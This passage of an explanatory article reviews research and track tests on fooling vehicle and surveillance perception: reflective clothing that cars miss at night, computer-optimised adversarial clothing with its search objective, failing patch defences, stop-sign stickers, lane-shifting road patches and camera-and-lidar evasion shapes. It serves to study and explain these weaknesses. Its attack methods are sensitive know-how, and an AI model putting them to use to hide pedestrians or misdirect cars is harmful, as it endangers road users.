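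| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

In 2019 the older cars hit the dummy in all 16 night runs and gave no warning. Six years later, the newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs, or 60 per cent.

High-visibility clothing made almost no difference to the night total. The cars avoided a collision in 13 runs with it and 12 without, though results differed between cars. The Malibu did better with the high-visibility clothing, but with only five runs, a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in four even if the clothing had no effect. The Accord braked in three of its five runs with ordinary clothes and in none with the high-visibility outfit, which would happen by chance about one time in twelve. That isn't strong evidence by itself, but it is more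 persuasive because the CR-V, another Honda, never slowed for the reflective jacket.

### The German tests of 2026

In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC published a tougher test of the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. According to ecomento's *ADAC-Studie* (2026), the testers drove each car at night towards adult and child dummies in dark clothes to find the highest speed at which it could still avoid a collision. They then repeated the run at that speed with the dummies in reflective clothing.

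All six cars stopped for an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but nearly all failed when the adult wore the standard reflective workwear of builders, police and ambulance crews. All six had stopped for the child in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes coped once the child had reflective clothing and a school bag. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that even the Mercedes warned too late or braked only partly when the adult wore the workwear.

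ADAC tested each car at the highest speed it could manage, which left no time to spare, so even a slight delay in detection would cause a collision. A failure therefore doesn't mean that the car never detected the dummy, although some cars didn't brake at all. The lack of spare time also makes the success with the vest more impressive. ADAC warns against ranking the cars because their test speeds differed. The child's outfit changed in two ways at once, so the school bag may have contributed to the result by altering the outline of a small body.

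IIHS, AAA and ADAC published their results without any explanation from the carmakers. IIHS said manufacturers were already working on night performance because its ratings now emphasise it. ADAC wants software updates. Carmakers face little outside pressure to handle reflective clothing in particular. wallstreet-online's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* notes that pedestrian emergency braking has been compulsory on newly registered cars since July 2026, but the law doesn't require it to work in this situation. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, doesn't vary the clothes in its night tests, according to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*.

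### Why might a reflective strip hide someone?

The three organisations measured what the cars did but didn't publish the bounding boxes and scores from inside the perception systems, so every explanation of the failures is still conjecture.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips visually break up the body. The strips glare in headlights while the black cloth between them stays dark, so the camera may record separate bright bars instead of a dim but complete person. A detector trained on pictures of complete people could give those bars a low score, and the software would then discard them. If the camera lowered its exposure to reduce the glare, the cloth would look even darker.

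Drivers quickly recognise a walking person from the way strips on the joints move. A detector that examines one frame at a time cannot use that motion.

ADAC's experts suspect that strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers, cause the problem. This fits their results, since a vest has no strips on the legs and every car passed with the vest. It doesn't fit the result for the CR-V, which didn't react to a dummy in a reflective jacket and plain black trousers. There may be more than one fault, since the Mazda did better with the jacket than with black clothes at two of the three lighting levels but never slowed for the strips.

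In the AAA tests, the Accord avoided a dummy in high-visibility clothes five times out of five by day, but failed to avoid it five times out of five at night in the same clothes. The colour and cut of the clothes therefore can't be enough to hide a pedestrian from the car. The headlights' reflection is the most likely cause of the night failures, though darkness alone had already made the car unreliable.

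ADAC thinks the sensors detect the person but the software fails to classify them. The radar evidence gives this some support, because reflective cloth shouldn't hide a body from radar. Two of the three cars in the IIHS test had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that kept hitting the dummy had it. Auto.cz reports that ADAC's six cars included some with radar and some with only cameras. A plausible explanation is that these systems don't brake hard for a radar echo until the camera confirms that it is a person, because otherwise they would also brake for harmless metal objects.

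Kidd and Spivey also wonder whether the standard tests are partly to blame. If every official dummy wears similar plain clothes, carmakers may tune their software to that dummy. The CR-V's good rating and its poor results with the jacket fit this explanation but don't prove it.

### Should pedestrians stop wearing reflectors?

ADAC says no, and the stopping distances support that answer. The Swedish insurer Folksam, cited in Dagens PS's *Livsfara*, estimates that a driver on low beams sees a pedestrian with a good reflector from up to 125 metres away, but one in dark clothes only from 20 to 30 metres. The car in the earlier example needs about 32 metres to stop, roughly 20 while the driver takes a second and a half to react and 12 to brake. The driver will therefore probably see someone in dark clothes too late, but has plenty of room to stop for someone wearing a reflector.

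That advice assumes a human driver. If a driverless car had the Accord's weakness, the reflector would only do harm. None of these tests involved a driverless car, though, and many driverless cars carry lidar, which might well prevent the failure.

### What a game can find that a track can't

Players in the street game won by looking less like people, while dummies in the track tests went undetected in clothes designed to make people stand out. The Bristol players were unlikely to discover the problem with the clothing, because the game took place in the afternoon, without headlights to light up reflective strips.

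A game can try many disguises quickly. According to Asian Art Museum's *How (not) to get hit by a self-driving car*, a round lasts one to three minutes and several people play together, so an afternoon can produce dozens of ideas that engineers might not have thought to test. By comparison, IIHS needed 167 runs on a closed track to cover four outfits and three cars. But a win in the game shows only that one public detector, at a threshold the artists chose, gave a low score to somebody near a stationary camera. The game had no tracker to fill in missed detections, no second sensor and no brakes.

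A track test includes all of that, and it can reveal a failure even if nobody knows which part of the car caused it. Its weakness is that testers have to choose the outfits in advance. IIHS, AAA and ADAC chose sensible ones that road workers and schoolchildren wear. They didn't put the dummy on its hands and knees, under a blanket or behind two pushchairs, so their results don't show whether the tricks from Bristol would work on a production car. The pushchairs seem the best trick to test first, because people push them across roads without trying to fool a camera.

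## How is clothing designed by computer to defeat a person detector?

Players in the Bristol street game had to guess which disguises would work. Someone with a copy of the detector can use software to search for a disguise, then print the result on cloth. The wearer can stand and walk normally.

### Searching for a pattern

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, describe how it works. The attacker needs photographs of people and white-box access to a detector. The software starts with an arbitrary pattern and repeats four steps:

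1. It changes the pattern at random, for example by tilting or darkening it, and pastes it onto the people in a batch of photographs.
2. It runs the detector and notes the highest person score in each photograph.
3. It works backwards through the network to find out, for every dot in the pattern, which small change of colour would lower that score.
4. It changes all the dots slightly in those directions.

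Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, used settings that amount to about 60,000 rounds for one outfit. Written as a formula, the search looks for the pattern *p* that minimises

average over *x* and *t* of *S*(*x* ⊕ *t*(*p*)) + α · TV(*p*) + β · NPS(*p*)

Here *x* is a photograph, *t* is a random change to the pattern *p*, and *x* ⊕ *t*(*p*) is the photograph with the changed pattern pasted onto the person. *S* is the highest score the detector gives to any person box in that picture. The software tries to lower the highest score because the detector needs only one box to find the wearer.

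TV stands for total variation, which adds up the colour differences between neighbouring dots. If black is 0 and white is 1, a row of four dots that goes black, white, black, white has a total variation of 3, while black, black, white, white has a total variation of 1. This penalty favours larger areas of even colour over visible noise, which a camera would blur at a distance.

The non-printability score (NPS) adds up how far each dot's colour is from the nearest colour the printer can make. Without it, the software might rely on a green that is vivid on a screen but dull on cloth. The numbers α and β set the weight of the two penalties relative to the detector's score. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) avoid the second penalty by building each garment's pattern from six colours already matched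 to the printer's inks.

Attackers can also target more than the score. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) add one term that pushes boxes away from the person's true position and another that interferes with non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector deletes duplicate boxes around the same object. They argue that if a patch only lowers the score, the other parts of the detector can compensate. Removing either of these terms, or the one that lowers the score, made their patch weaker.

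### Why the search averages over many views

The average over *t* is called the expectation over transformations. Suppose pattern A gives its wearer a score of 0.05 from the front but 0.9 from behind and from either side, while pattern B gives 0.4 from all four directions. Software that tested only the front view would choose A, which fails when the wearer turns. Averaged over the four views, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.4, so the software chooses B, which stays below a threshold of 0.5 from all four directions.

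The software picks a few random views in each round because nobody can test every possible one. The 2019 method varied the patch's position, rotation, brightness and contrast, and added noise. Zhou and colleagues simulate a person walking in cloth that folds according to its weight and stiffness, and vary the camera angle, light and background. When they left out the cloth simulation, the success rate of the real printed clothes fell from 86 to 57 per cent.

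A plain average has a weakness, though. Suppose pattern C scores 0.1 in three frames of a video and 0.9 in the fourth. Its average is 0.3, better than B's 0.4, yet C reveals its wearer in one frame out of four. Zhou and colleagues therefore give more weight to the frames in which the pattern does worst. If *L*ₜ is the score in frame *t*, its weight is

*w*ₜ = exp(γ*L*ₜ) / Σₖ exp(γ*L*ₖ), with γ = 2

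The bad frame now gets 62 per cent of the weight instead of 25, and C's weighted score rises to 0.6. B's stays at 0.4, so the software ranks B above C again. This is what "sequence-level" means in the paper's title. In tests with real clothes, the detector never found the wearer in 40 per cent of the videos, compared with 4 per cent without the sequence-level method.

### From a held patch to a whole outfit

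The 2019 patch was a flat printed square that a person held at the waist. A reader of Bruce Schneier's blog imagined taking that printout into traffic. In 2020, other researchers printed patches on T-shirts and simulated how cloth wrinkles. A patch on the chest still has to face the camera, so in 2022 another group designed a pattern that repeats across a whole outfit so that some of it is visible from any side. In 2023, members of the same group optimised the pattern on a 3D model of a clothed person and made it resemble ordinary camouflage. Zhang and colleagues use that 3D method but drop the camouflage because they don't need the clothes to look natural.

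Much of the progress comes from covering more of the body. In simulations against YOLOv5, a popular fast detector, Wang and colleagues found that the 2019 patch hid people 13 per cent of the time, and 62 per cent when it was repeated over the whole outfit. Repeating a newer patch, AdvReal, over the whole outfit raised its success rate from 73 to 97 per cent.

Wang and colleagues' own design, AdvTiles, reached 97.5 per cent, only slightly more than the repeated AdvReal patch. The main advantage of AdvTiles is that it looks like normal camouflage. The software designs a set of small tiles with matching edges and chooses where to put each one, adjusting the tiles and the layout together.

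### How well do the printed clothes work?

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing designed to fool detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, which records body heat. Each spot on the clothing is either printed fabric, which changes the colour image, or thin aluminium film, which changes the heat image. Adding a thermal camera therefore doesn't necessarily protect a system.

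The table gives results for real clothes in front of real cameras. The Faster R-CNN detector first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies each one, while the YOLO detectors locate and classify objects in one pass.

| Study | Clothing | Detector | Wearers and distance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Shirt and trousers | Faster R-CNN | 2 people, mainly at 4 m | 96% |
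| Zhou and colleagues | Shirt, trousers and hat | YOLOv3 | Number not given, walking from 3 m | 86% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Shirt and trousers with aluminium film | Several visible-and-thermal systems | 5 people, 2–15 m | 61–79% |
| Wang and colleagues | Camouflage T-shirt and trousers | Not specified for the physical test | Not given in the main paper | Above 90% at most angles |

The researchers ran these tests on videos of people in front of a camera, using detectors that were research models anyone can download. None of the tests involved a driving system.

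The samples are also small. The physical success rates that Zhang and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from 128 frames, 64 of each wearer turning in a circle. Yan and colleagues ran their physical tests at even closer range. Volunteers wore a patch 24 centimetres square and stood 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle.

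Removing the hat from Zhou and colleagues' outfit reduced its success rate from 86 to 62 per cent, probably because detectors rely heavily on the head to recognise a person.

### Why the percentages don't compare

A study's success rate depends on what it counts as a miss. Zhang and colleagues count a person as detected only if a box scores above 0.5 and overlaps the person's true box by more than 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Zhou and colleagues set the limits at 0.3 for the score and 0.1 for the overlap. A wearer whose box is well placed but scores 0.4 therefore counts as hidden in Zhang's study and detected in Zhou's.

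The overlap rule alone can greatly change a result. In *VFACamou*, a study of camouflage against drones, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-tested the repeating pattern from 2022 in simulation against Faster R-CNN. The pattern hid people 12 per cent of the time when an overlap of a tenth counted as detection, and 62 per cent when the overlap had to be a half. So in about half of the cases, the detector put a box on the person but the box fitted badly. A car might well brake for such a box, so the lower figure seems more relevant to driving.

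In Zhu and colleagues' test, the detectors also missed 9 to 20 per cent of people wearing ordinary clothes, so the special clothing wasn't responsible for all of the 61 to 79 per cent.

### Would the clothes fool an unfamiliar detector?

An attacker who can't inspect a car's software has to design clothing against a different detector and rely on it fooling the car's detector too. Zhou and colleagues designed their outfit against YOLOv3, then ran the same videos through four other detectors. The outfit's success rate ranged from 84 per cent on a newer YOLO model to 63 per cent on Deformable DETR, which has a very different design.

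A pattern designed against one detector can also fail almost completely against another. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, a pattern designed against a detector that merges the colour and heat images at the start hid people 95 per cent of the time from another detector of that type, but only 1 per cent of the time from a system that searches the two images separately. A single pattern designed against four types of system at once worked 76 to 99 per cent of the time against detectors not used in the design.

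Yan and colleagues designed a patch on each of eight detectors and tested it on all eight, making 64 pairings. They measured average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many false boxes it produces. They set the detector's output without a patch as 100, and every pairing scored below 45 with the patch. The patches were pasted into digital pictures, so the results don't show that they would work as well across detectors after printing.

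To fool an unfamiliar car, a contestant would therefore do best to design clothing that defeats several public detectors, though the car's own network might not share their weaknesses.

### A few metres from the camera

The woman in the earlier example steps out 40 metres ahead of a car that needs 12 metres to stop. A coat has to hide her between those two distances. Whether it works at 4 metres matters little, because the car is by then too close to stop. Of the physical tests in the table, only the one by Zhu and colleagues reports distances beyond 12 metres, and its longest was 15 metres.

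Distance weakens the patterns. Wang and colleagues simulated AdvTiles between 3 and 9 metres and compared it with a random camouflage that they hadn't optimised:

| Distance | AdvTiles | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 96% | 17% |
| 6 m | 93% | 30% |
| 9 m | 61% | 32% |

The advantage of the optimised pattern falls from 79 percentage points to 29, partly because the detector increasingly misses people in any camouflage. The distances don't translate directly to a road, because the simulated pictures were only 416 pixels wide. A car's camera may record much more detail, so the pattern might still work from further away. Wang and colleagues used street scenes from a driving dataset as backgrounds, in sun, rain, dusk and darkness, but they tested the pictures only on a detector.

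The viewing angle may matter too. Zhou and colleagues designed the pattern for a steep downward view, like a security camera's, and filmed from that angle at a height of 2.5 to 3 metres. A car's camera sees a distant pedestrian almost horizontally.

*Dynamic Deception* describes an earlier attack in which researchers put a computer-designed patch on a pedestrian's clothes to disrupt Transfuser, a driving program, in the CARLA simulator. The pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, which made the patch look unrealistically large and kept it in view. In the paper's own simulations, a single pedestrian at the roadside wasn't enough to make the whole system fail, so its attack uses two pedestrians wearing parts of a stop sign.

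### The coat that won a prize

In November 2022, four graduate students from Wuhan University won a first prize for a computer-designed coat called InvisDefense at the first Huawei Cup, a public cybersecurity contest for Chinese postgraduates sponsored by the technology company Huawei. The contest didn't involve cars. Silicon UK's *Chinese Students Invent AI ‘Invisibility Cloak’* dates the award to 27 November.

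The team won in the creative works section with its own project. Wuhan University (2023) describes months of preparation and a presentation in the final, but doesn't mention a set detector that every team had to beat. The university's teams won five first prizes, so the award doesn't mean that the coat ranked first in the whole contest. The competition's fourth edition drew 1,053 teams from 188 universities and research institutions, according to Central China Normal University.

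The coat relies on a printed camouflage pattern by day, and at night four irregular pieces of warming or cooling material inside it disturb a thermal camera's image. The students wanted a pattern that people wouldn't notice either, and the university says they found one after about 700 failed attempts. A complete set costs less than 500 yuan (about 70 dollars), the team's supervisor, Wang Zheng, says in South China Morning Post's *How Chinese students came up with an ‘invisibility cloak’*.

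News reports repeated the claim that the coat reduced the accuracy of pedestrian detection by 57 per cent. The figure comes from a trial on the university's campus, and VICE's *Chinese Students Invent Coat That Makes People Invisible to AI Security Cameras* says the students used the security cameras there. Wang mentioned smart cars as machines that recognise pedestrians, but the published accounts don't describe a test on one. They also don't give the number of wearers, the distances or the number of frames.

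It isn't clear what the 57 per cent is a share of. Suppose the cameras detected people in ordinary clothes in 90 per cent of frames. If the coat removed 57 per cent of those detections, the cameras would still detect the wearer in 39 per cent of frames. If it lowered the rate by 57 percentage points, they would detect the wearer in 33 per cent. In the earlier example, detections in about a third of frames were enough for a car to keep track of the woman and brake early, provided that they were spread evenly.

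Wei Hui, who designed the coat's core algorithm, and Wang co-wrote a paper on the idea behind its night half, *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They stuck warming and cooling pastes to people's bodies and filmed them with a thermal camera attached to a phone. The pastes hid people more than 90 per cent of the time at 1 and 2 metres. Farther away, in tests at up to 4 metres, success fell to about 34 per cent, partly because the camera's resolution was too low to show the shapes clearly. The whole physical test used 112 images. It covered only thermal cameras, so it can't explain a result from daytime cameras.

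### Why do defences against patches fail against clothes?

Engineers have developed many ways to protect detectors from patches. Zhang and colleagues tested nine of them on Faster R-CNN with four sets of real clothes. They designed the first set against the undefended detector, the second against a version with adversarial training, the third against a version with feature clipping, and the fourth against all three at once. The table shows how often the first and fourth sets hid their wearers.

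| Defence | What it does | Clothes designed against the undefended detector | Clothes designed against all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the detector on deliberately altered pictures | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD | Filters out areas with unusually busy detail | 25% | 70% |
| LGS | Tones down areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply | 28% | 83% |
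| UDF | Adds a specially trained frame to the picture | 73% | 81% |
| Jedi | Finds areas of unpredictable detail and paints over them | 79% | 88% |
| APE | Finds suspicious areas and limits their effect inside the network | 92% | 95% |
| FNC (feature clipping) | Caps unusually strong signals inside the network | 95% | 98% |
| SAC | Uses a second network to find patches and remove them | 96% | 96% |
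| NAPGuard | Uses a second network to find patches | 96% | 96% |

Some defences worked well against the clothes designed for the undefended detector. But the set designed against all three versions of the detector hid its wearers at least 64.84 per cent of the time with any of the nine defences, only two of which the researchers had used in designing it. So an attacker may not need to know which defence a detector has.

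The patch finders, SAC and NAPGuard, produced exactly the same results as no defence, probably because they found nothing to remove. They were trained to detect a compact, odd-looking area on an otherwise ordinary picture, but these clothes cover the wearer from neck to ankles, leaving no normal shirt around the pattern for contrast. Detecting the pattern might not help much anyway, because removing it also removes most of the person.

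A more sensitive patch finder can make the detector miss people who aren't trying to fool it. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues also dressed a figure in a random, harmless pattern. The detector's average precision was 89 out of 100 without a defence and 48 with SAC. A car with that defence might fail to detect pedestrians wearing busy prints.

Size defeats feature clipping in another way. This defence caps the unusually strong signals that a patch usually produces inside the network. Zhang and colleagues tested it with square patches of different sizes. The smallest had sides a fifth as long as the diagonal of the box around the person, or about 36 centimetres for someone 170 centimetres tall whose box is 60 centimetres wide. Against the smallest patches, the defended detector kept an average precision above 53, while the undefended one fell to 37.

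When they enlarged the patch by half, to about 54 centimetres in this example, and designed it against the defended detector, the defence no longer helped. The researchers kept the patch at 300 by 300 dots, so its advantage must have come from covering more of the person. Perhaps it disturbs many parts of the network moderately, without producing any signal strong enough for the cap to matter. A large patch designed without the defence in mind still failed. A board that size would be hard to carry without attracting attention, but a shirt and trousers cover more of the body and look much less strange.

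Adversarial training doesn't depend on finding a patch, and it had the best result in the table. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested wasn't meant for clothes, because it trained the detector on pictures in which every pixel was changed by a tiny amount. Clothes designed against it hid their wearers 77 per cent of the time.

Training a detector on the attack it will face may work better. Wei and colleagues retrained their thermal detector on pictures of people with the warming and cooling patches, then attacked it again in simulation. Its average precision was 92 with the attack and 95 without. The test doesn't show whether the detector would withstand a different design. Zhu and colleagues tried eight defences against their clothes, including adversarial training, and the clothes still evaded detection at least 70 per cent of the time.

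The detector with adversarial training also did worse as the wearers moved away. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the training makes small objects harder to detect. A carmaker would have to weigh this drawback carefully, because any pedestrian 40 metres away appears small to the detector, including one in ordinary clothes.

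## How do altered signs, road surfaces and false sensor signals deceive a car?

An attacker can also fool a car without wearing anything, by altering a sign, the road surface or an object in the road, or by sending a false signal to one of the car's sensors. The error then starts in a different part of the driving system, and the attacker faces different practical limits.

### Stickers on a stop sign

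The best-known altered sign is a stop sign that software classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made it by putting a few black and white stickers on a real sign, as described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). A computer chose the pattern with the kind of search later used to design the clothes. It first altered the whole face of the sign to find where changes had the most effect, then limited the stickers to those areas. The researchers shaped the stickers like graffiti so that drivers would ignore them.

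The researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at up to 40 feet (12 metres), and the software read it as a speed limit every time. The margin was sometimes narrow, as in one close photograph where the software gave "Speed Limit 45" a score of 0.39 and "Stop" 0.30. The researchers then filmed the sign with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. The software misread it as the speed limit in 84.8 per cent of the frames they tested.

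The researchers had built this software themselves. It was a classifier, which gives a whole picture one label. They cropped each picture down to the sign by hand, so the software did not have to find the sign in a street scene, as a car must before reading it.

### Does a moving car's changing view protect it?

Shortly before the sticker paper appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that such patterns hardly threaten a moving car. They reasoned that a pattern computed for one picture works only from about one distance, because the sign grows in the image as the car approaches and the details of the pattern fall on different pixels. The software might misread a few frames but would get most of them right.

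To test this, they printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, a detector found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs but only 29 per cent of those altered by one of the methods. At a metre and a half, it found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones. The alteration made almost no difference at that distance, but the detector was also missing most of the unaltered signs, so the result is weak evidence of how the alteration would affect a detector good enough for a car.

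Athalye replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), published by OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary patterns are fragile. A network that mistook an altered picture of a cat for a desktop computer recognised the cat again once he enlarged the picture by 0.2 per cent. But he then used a computer to search for a pattern that worked across many random sizes, positions and rotations, and the resulting picture fooled the network under all of them. Designers of adversarial clothing now use this method of averaging over views.

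In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues extended the method to solid objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with a computed pattern on its shell and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. They found that a pattern generally has to be more visible to work from a wider range of views.

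The turtle was a counterexample to the claim that changing views defeat every such pattern. But it had fooled only a classifier, and the Illinois group's next paper focused on the difference between classifiers and detectors. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two public detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

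They suggested several reasons. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance, which was the point in dispute. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, usually a little off-centre, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled before the labelling step. The sticker team's classifier also used pictures only 32 pixels square, so an attacker needed to change fewer pixels.

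By December the Illinois researchers had themselves fooled detectors. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry covered the whole face of a stop sign with a computed pattern and drove past it. Their first two designs worked well when pasted into video but did little once printed. The detector found the printed signs in 65 and 43 per cent of frames, and a smaller ordinary sign nearby in 58 and 48 per cent. A third, much more extreme design lowered the rate to 37 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the ordinary sign. Small stickers mostly failed, and signs close to the camera were hard to hide. *ShapeShifter* (2018) objected that even a person would have trouble seeing the altered sign against its background.

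*ShapeShifter* applied the averaging method to detectors and produced stop signs that Faster R-CNN consistently mistook for other objects in drive-by tests. The sticker team also adapted its method to detectors. Its version of YOLO proposes 1,805 boxes for every picture, and the search lowered the highest stop-sign score among them. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), YOLO missed the sign in 72.5 per cent of outdoor frames when a printed poster covered it, and in 63.5 per cent when it had only stickers. The same poster fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2 per cent of outdoor frames.

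So the Illinois group was wrong to expect that a car's movement would defeat these patterns, but right that fooling a classifier is weak evidence that a pattern will fool a detector. Eykholt and colleagues report the later result only for distances up to 30 feet (9 metres). The car in the earlier example needs 12 metres to stop, so if the detector misses the sign only in the last 9, the error may come too late to keep the car from stopping. The team left tests on moving vehicles to later work, and commercial sign recognition may behave differently from a public detector.

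They also made stickers that caused YOLO to detect stop signs where there were none, though they called these results preliminary. The stop-sign clothing in *Dynamic Deception* (2026) uses a similar idea.

### Why must a road patch push the same way every time?

Many cars can keep themselves in the middle of a lane while a human supervises. A camera and a neural network find the lane lines, the software draws a path midway between them, and a controller steers along it. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) presents a road patch designed to make the network misplace the lines. The patch looks like a dirty repair to the tarmac, uses only shades of grey and leaves the real lane markings visible.

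Misplacing the lane lines in a single frame barely moves the car, because Openpilot, the system the researchers attacked, limits how quickly the steering can turn. At 45 mph, one such frame shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. The car has to move 735 millimetres to leave its lane on a motorway, and the researchers required this to happen within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard.

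The movement builds up quickly if every frame is wrong in the same direction. As a rough calculation, suppose that each frame turns the wheels slightly further left and nothing turns them back. The effect of one such turn grows with the square of the time, so the first turn has moved the car 0.3 millimetres after one frame, 0.3 × 2² after two and 0.3 × 3² after three. Each later frame adds a turn of its own. After 19 frames, a little under a second, the car has moved

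0.3 × (1² + 2² + … + 19²) = 741 millimetres

and is out of its lane. If the patch bent the lines left in one frame and right in the next, the controller would keep undoing its own turns. The car would then move only about 6 centimetres in the same time.

Each turn the car makes changes what the camera sees next, so Sato and colleagues simulated the car's motion while designing the patch and updated the picture after every turn. A 12-metre patch designed this way pushed the car out of its lane in 66 per cent of trials. A patch designed by averaging over random views of a single frame never succeeded, and a painted false lane line succeeded in 2.5 per cent of trials.

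The researchers' main test used 80 scenarios from recorded drives, with the patch added digitally. The attack succeeded at least 97.5 per cent of the time, and the car left its lane after 0.9 seconds on average, too soon for most drivers to react. The researchers then ran openpilot in a driving simulator with a 70-metre patch. The car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions in each of two scenes.

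The evidence from real equipment is more limited. The researchers printed a miniature road and patch at one-twelfth scale and put openpilot's own camera in front of it. The software output a steering angle of more than 20 degrees to the left, close to the predicted angle. For a test with a real Toyota Camry, they fed false lane positions directly into openpilot instead of laying a patch. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Its automatic emergency braking never activated. The Camry trials show what a car may do after its lane estimate goes wrong, but not whether a full-size patch on a real road would cause that error.

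An attacker would also have to lay a large patch without anyone stopping them, and know the target's software well. Openpilot's code is public, unlike most carmakers'. Patches designed for one version of openpilot's lane network worked on other versions 63 per cent of the time on average. As a defence, Sato and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's lane lines with a detailed map. Driverless cars often carry such maps, but driver-assistance systems generally didn't in 2020.

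The 2020 attack's success rate may no longer hold because Openpilot has changed. The attack bent the detected lane lines, which a separate step then used to work out the steering. In the single-network version that Chen and colleagues described in 2025, the planned path does not have to follow the detected lines.

### The painted wall

In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, published a video called "Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?" He blocked a road with a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead, and sent two cars towards it. One was a Tesla Model Y, which relies on cameras, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. The other was a prototype with lidar, based on a Lexus RX according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. The Tesla smashed through the wall at 40 mph, according to ZME Science, while the lidar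 car stopped.

A single camera image contains no distances, but software can use the car's movement as a clue to them. On a real road, nearby markings grow in the image much faster than distant hills, whereas everything on a flat wall grows at nearly the same rate. The Tesla's software apparently didn't use that clue in time. A lidar measures the distance to the wall whatever is painted on it.

The wall was the last of six tests, most of which used a mannequin in the road. Overclock3D's *YouTuber defeats Tesla Autopilot in cartoonish fashion* reports that the lidar car passed all six and the Tesla failed half. TweakTown's *Tesla Autopilot crash test against wall painted to look like a road* reports that, besides failing the wall test, the Tesla did not detect the mannequin in fog or in rain. It passed in clear weather and with bright lights shining at it. The failures in bad weather matter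 more for road safety, since drivers encounter rain and fog far more often than painted walls.

Critics complained most that Rober had used Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced software, although his video's title referred to a self-driving car. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) points out that FSD was also a Level 2 system, which a human has to supervise. Other critics questioned the editing and alleged that the video was an undisclosed advertisement for Luminar, which made the lidar. Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* reports that Rober released raw footage in response.

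Some viewers also noticed that Autopilot had switched itself off just before the crash. Electrek found that this happened a fraction of a second before impact, too late for the car to stop. Under the usual counting rule, a crash is still attributed to Autopilot if the system was on within the five seconds before it.

Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with FSD. His Model Y, which had an older computer and ran FSD 12.5.4.2, failed to detect the wall on several attempts, and he had to brake hard each time, InsideEVs reports. Futurism adds that the car's display showed the wall only after he had crept forward until he almost touched it. He then tried a Tesla Cybertruck with a newer computer and FSD 13.2.8, and the truck stopped by itself both times.

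The Cybertruck detected the painted wall using only cameras, which answers part of the criticism. But the test doesn't show what made the difference, because the vehicle, computer, software and light had all changed. The Cybertruck runs took place in the evening, according to MotorBiscuit, so a painted daytime scene might have looked out of place. Paul also left out the mannequin and the rain, according to Carscoops, so he didn't repeat the tests closest to ordinary driving. Both videos predate most of the driverless Teslas now operating in Texas, and offer little evidence of how those cars would respond.

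### Objects that neither camera nor lidar detects

Adding a lidar does not necessarily solve the problem, although Rober's video might suggest that it does. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed an object's shape and not just its surface pattern, which alters both the camera image and the lidar points. Their software started with a digital model of a traffic cone, a bench or a toy car and shifted the points on its surface by about 3 centimetres on average, searching for a shape that neither the camera's detector nor the lidar's would find. In a survey of 105 people, the altered cone seemed as innocent as an ordinary one.

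The researchers tested each object in 100 recorded driving scenes and counted a success only if both detectors missed it. The success rate was 91 to 100 per cent, depending on the object and the pair of detectors. The result doesn't depend on how a car matches the two detectors' boxes, because no matching rule can recover an object that both detectors missed.

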